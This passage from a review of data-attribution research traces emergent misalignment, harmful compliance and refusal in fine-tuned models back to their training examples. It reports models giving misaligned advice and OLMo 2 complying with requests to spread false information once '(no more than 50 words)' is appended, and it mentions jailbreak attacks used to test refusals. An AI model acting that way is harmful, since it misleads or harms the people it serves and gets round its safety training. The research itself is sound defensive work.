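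To get a gradient for the tendency itself rather than for one particular answer, they sampled ten answers to each question, had a language model score them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. The weighted sum estimates how the average score changes with the parameters.

After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. Removing the most influential 20 percent of the examples lowered this to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random 20 percent made hardly any difference. When the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the results were almost the same.

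These figures do not fit an additive model. If we treat the original model's rate as zero, the scores of all the examples add up to 45 points. Removing the bottom fifth raised the rate by 10 points, so the scores in that fifth would have to sum to −10 and those in the other four to 55. The top fifth would account for at least a quarter of the 55, about 14 points, so removing it should have lowered the rate to 31 percent or less.

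A different rule fits better. Suppose that the rate is the average of a score for each example instead of the sum. The two removals then imply an average score of 65 in the top fifth, 5 in the bottom fifth and about 52 in between. The table compares the two rules with the measurements:

| Training data | Sum of scores | Average of scores | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 36% | 45% | About 45% |
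| Random 5% | 2% | 45% | Slightly above 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | 31% or less | 40% (fitted) | About 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | 55% (fitted) | 55% (fitted) | Almost 55% |
| Least influential 5% only | 0% | 5% or less | About 20% |

The result for a random 5 percent is the hardest to reconcile with additivity, since 295 pieces of bad advice had about the same effect as all 5,900. Converting the rates to log-odds would not remove the discrepancy. If the original rate was 2 percent, the full dataset raised the log-odds by 3.7, so under additivity a random twentieth should have raised them by only 0.2, for a rate of about 2.4 percent.

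The effect of the least influential examples also changes sign depending on the other training data. Training on them alone makes a well-behaved model misaligned, but adding them to the rest of the data lowers the rate of misalignment because they are milder than the other examples. Any single score for such an example is therefore wrong in one of the two settings. The averaging rule allows for this change of sign, although it too underestimates how harmful these examples are alone.

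Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal parts by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment rose fairly steadily with influence, from 20 points below the rate for a model trained on a random tenth of the data to 20 points above it. The scores therefore ranked the examples usefully throughout, even though adding them up would have given badly wrong predictions.

Part of the difference comes from how well the models learned the task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice within the training subject a little less than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for models trained on the full dataset. The content of the examples may explain another part. One of the most influential advises a digital strategist to avoid courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course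 to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice did tend to score higher, but choosing examples by such qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The researchers could not convincingly explain what makes an example influential, and they note that their method cannot detect interactions between kinds of examples.

A content classifier, WildGuard, did less well on the career advice, where removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference. The two methods were more evenly matched on a mixture of good and bad advice, which contained harmless data to tell apart from harmful. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC made more mistakes, yet removing the examples EK-FAC selected reduced misalignment slightly more. EK-FAC had performed poorly in Rosser and Lee's control, which also mixed good and bad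 data. It may have done better here because Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned with misaligned answers when computing the scores, which cancels whatever all answers have in common.

### How the most influential examples differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. In every one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. The rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance alone does not explain the differences between models.

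When Olmo was retrained on data filtered with other models' scores, its misalignment usually changed less than when its own scores were used. Models from Olmo's family were not clearly better substitutes than models from other families. An example's influence on misalignment therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it, much as the effect of a teacher's number sequences depended on the student.

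### Ranking by a concept instead of an answer

The wording of the answer being traced can distort the rankings that standard influence functions produce. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned answer about revenge that also mentions identity checks and privacy law. The groups of training examples that standard influence functions ranked highest for this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

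They kept the influence formula but changed the behaviour f. Instead of the probability of an answer, f is the strength of a concept such as "evil" in the model's activations:

f = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the vector of activations on a prompt x and v is the direction that represents the concept. For the revenge prompt, the top groups now concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

We get two shortcuts by replacing the Hessian, and the matrices that link activations to parameters, with the identity. The first measures along v the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer. The second measures along v only the activations on the training answer. On 1,000 examples, the full calculation took 1,170 seconds, the first shortcut 142 and the second 57.

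To test the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned, and had a language model rate from 0 to 100 how evil the answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the rating in every case, and the new method always outperformed ordinary influence functions. The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as misaligned opinions do, but became unreliable on mathematics problems with mistakes in them, where the simplest shortcut sometimes failed completely.

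Surprisingly, training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples, instead of removing them, could make a model much more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on only the top-ranked examples.

This is weaker evidence against additivity than the result for a random 5 percent of the career advice. Half of the full dataset was benign, and if benign examples have negative scores, a small harmful subset can exceed the total even when scores add. But the top 20 percent also left out most of the misaligned examples, so those examples cannot have added much beyond what the model learned from the selected ones.

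Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by people, about 2 to 3 percent of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the simplest shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. Some of the gain in safety may come from training on less data, since the evil rating generally rose with the amount of data. The differences in evil rating are also small on a scale of 100.

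### Tests on ordinary post-training data

In most of these successes, someone had planted the harmful examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a fault that arose on its own. Before training on preference data, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95 percent of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other formatting instructions had a similar effect.

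The method compares two differences in activations. The first is between the later model's harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal, averaged over 150 prompts. The second is between the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. Pairs rank highest when the two differences point in similar directions. In the top pairs, the prompt was a crude or harmful request, often with detailed instructions about style, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused.

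Out of 378,000 pairs, Xiao and Aranguri tried three interventions:

- Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the data, reduced the harmful answers by 63 percent.
- Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced them by 78 percent, with a small loss on school mathematics.
- Removing every pair that involved any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the responses, reduced them by 84 percent.

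Removing the pairs ranked highest by an LLM judge or a gradient method also reduced the behaviour, and worked better than using the probe when only a few thousand pairs were removed. The result from removing everything those four models wrote is less informative about individual examples. The ranking methods also identified different sets of four models as responsible.

*Follow the Gradient* applies a similar test to safety in general. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 by how closely their gradients matched those of about 43,000 unsafe responses. To keep the cost down, they used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and the gradients of its last four blocks. They removed the top 20 percent, trained other models on the rest, and attacked them with strings of text optimised to break refusals. The table gives the percentage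 of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | LLM judge's 20% removed | Gradient method's 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The gradient method beat random removal on all four models, and also did best against a second attack that approaches a harmful goal through several innocent-looking questions. Performance on other tasks stayed about the same. Scores from one small Qwen model also worked for Llama and Olmo. This is compatible with the disagreement between models on bad advice, because Paulo and colleagues also found that scores from another model work, though less well than a model's own, and Reddy and colleagues did not test whether each model's own gradients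 would have done better.

Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0 percent to 35.0, 33.7 and 30.3 percent when 5, 10 and 20 percent of the data was removed, but rose to 39.0 percent when 40 percent was removed. An additive ranking could account for this increase, since lower-ranked examples may have protective effects. But the second fifth of the ranking would then be holding the rate down by 8.7 points, and the remaining three fifths, which rank lower still, by at least another 26. The model may also have had too little data left, or examples may become more important to safety once others are gone. The experiment did not include a random removal of 40 percent for comparison.

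The removed examples are hard to interpret. The method removed 39 percent of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 whose examples include refusals of harmful requests, yet the models became safer. Perhaps a refusal and an unsafe reply on the same subject have similar gradients. In other parts of the dataset, the method tended to remove simple programming tasks and failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns only suggestive. Their tests cover only resistance to attack, not other tendencies such as sycophancy.

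### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Swapping the labels had more effect on OLMo 2 than deleting the same pairs. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger contrast in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They mainly studied abstention, a model's tendency to admit that a question has no reliable answer, in four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning data using influence functions, selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent, and compared the effects of deleting those examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting the answers while keeping the questions.

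Deleting the highest-ranked examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the size of the weight revealed no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers in these examples so that the assistant abstained made the models abstain more, and rewriting them so that it answered had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

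They then repeated the experiment with refusal in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives its safety score on one set of harmful prompts, which was 79.2 percent with unchanged data:

| Intervention | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
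| Rewrite as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Deleting the highest-ranked examples gave the same score as deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Rewriting either group as refusals improved the score, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. On these prompts, random examples rewritten as compliance did about as much damage as the best-chosen ones, but on another benchmark they did much less.

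The experiment suggests that a high-scoring example can be relevant to a behavior even if deleting it has little effect. Luo and colleagues describe a user who asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and an assistant that confidently compares them. The ranking correctly identifies this exchange as relevant to abstention. But if many other examples teach the same confidence, deleting this one changes little. Rewriting it adds a lesson that the rest of the data may lack. The size of the effect then measures the new answer's influence and is weak evidence of how much the old answer contributed.

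That distinction also limits what rewriting examples can fix. Stripping the asterisks from Olmo 3's data rewrote the examples too, but it did not reduce bold type. Luo and colleagues point out that their method suits behaviours with an obvious opposite answer, such as refusing and complying. The opposite answer is less clear for a liberal lean in a dataset of mostly mathematics and code.

### When removal works

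Removal tests tend to succeed when the trait is new to the model at the training stage under study. Midtrained Olmo 3 did not refuse the way the fine-tuned model did, and OLMo 2 did not comply with harmful requests before its preference training. Models also rarely showed general misalignment before researchers trained them on bad advice. By contrast, midtrained Olmo 3 already had most of the behaviours that survived removal. Removal can still fail when the trait is new, as it did for validating feelings, which Olmo 3 learned during fine-tuning.

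Removing examples also works better when the trait comes from a recognisable part of the data and researchers can remove nearly all of that part. In Rosser and Lee's control, the LLM judge found 97 percent of the financial advice, and deleting it eliminated the misalignment. Random removal caught only half of the advice and left three quarters of the misalignment. In the career data, every example was harmful and a random 5 percent was enough to produce the full effect, so deleting the top 20 percent could not have removed the trait. A developer who knows the harmful source should therefore delete all of it, and a classifier that recognises the source may be more useful for this than a ranking by influence.

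Such a source is easier to recognise in a narrow dataset, but the trait matters as much as the dataset. The preference data for OLMo 2 were broad, but removing examples worked because compliance with oddly formatted harmful requests came largely from one kind of pair. The coding data for Olmo 3 were narrow but still brought out a political lean.

The results for refusal do not fully agree. Rosser and Lee weakened it by deleting 10 to 25 percent of the data, with most success when they ranked documents using probes and a judge. Luo and colleagues deleted the 2.5 percent chosen by influence functions and could not weaken it. If several thousand examples teach refusal, the smaller deletion would leave most of them in place. Testing both kinds of ranking at several removal sizes on the same model would show whether the amount deleted or the ranking method made the difference.
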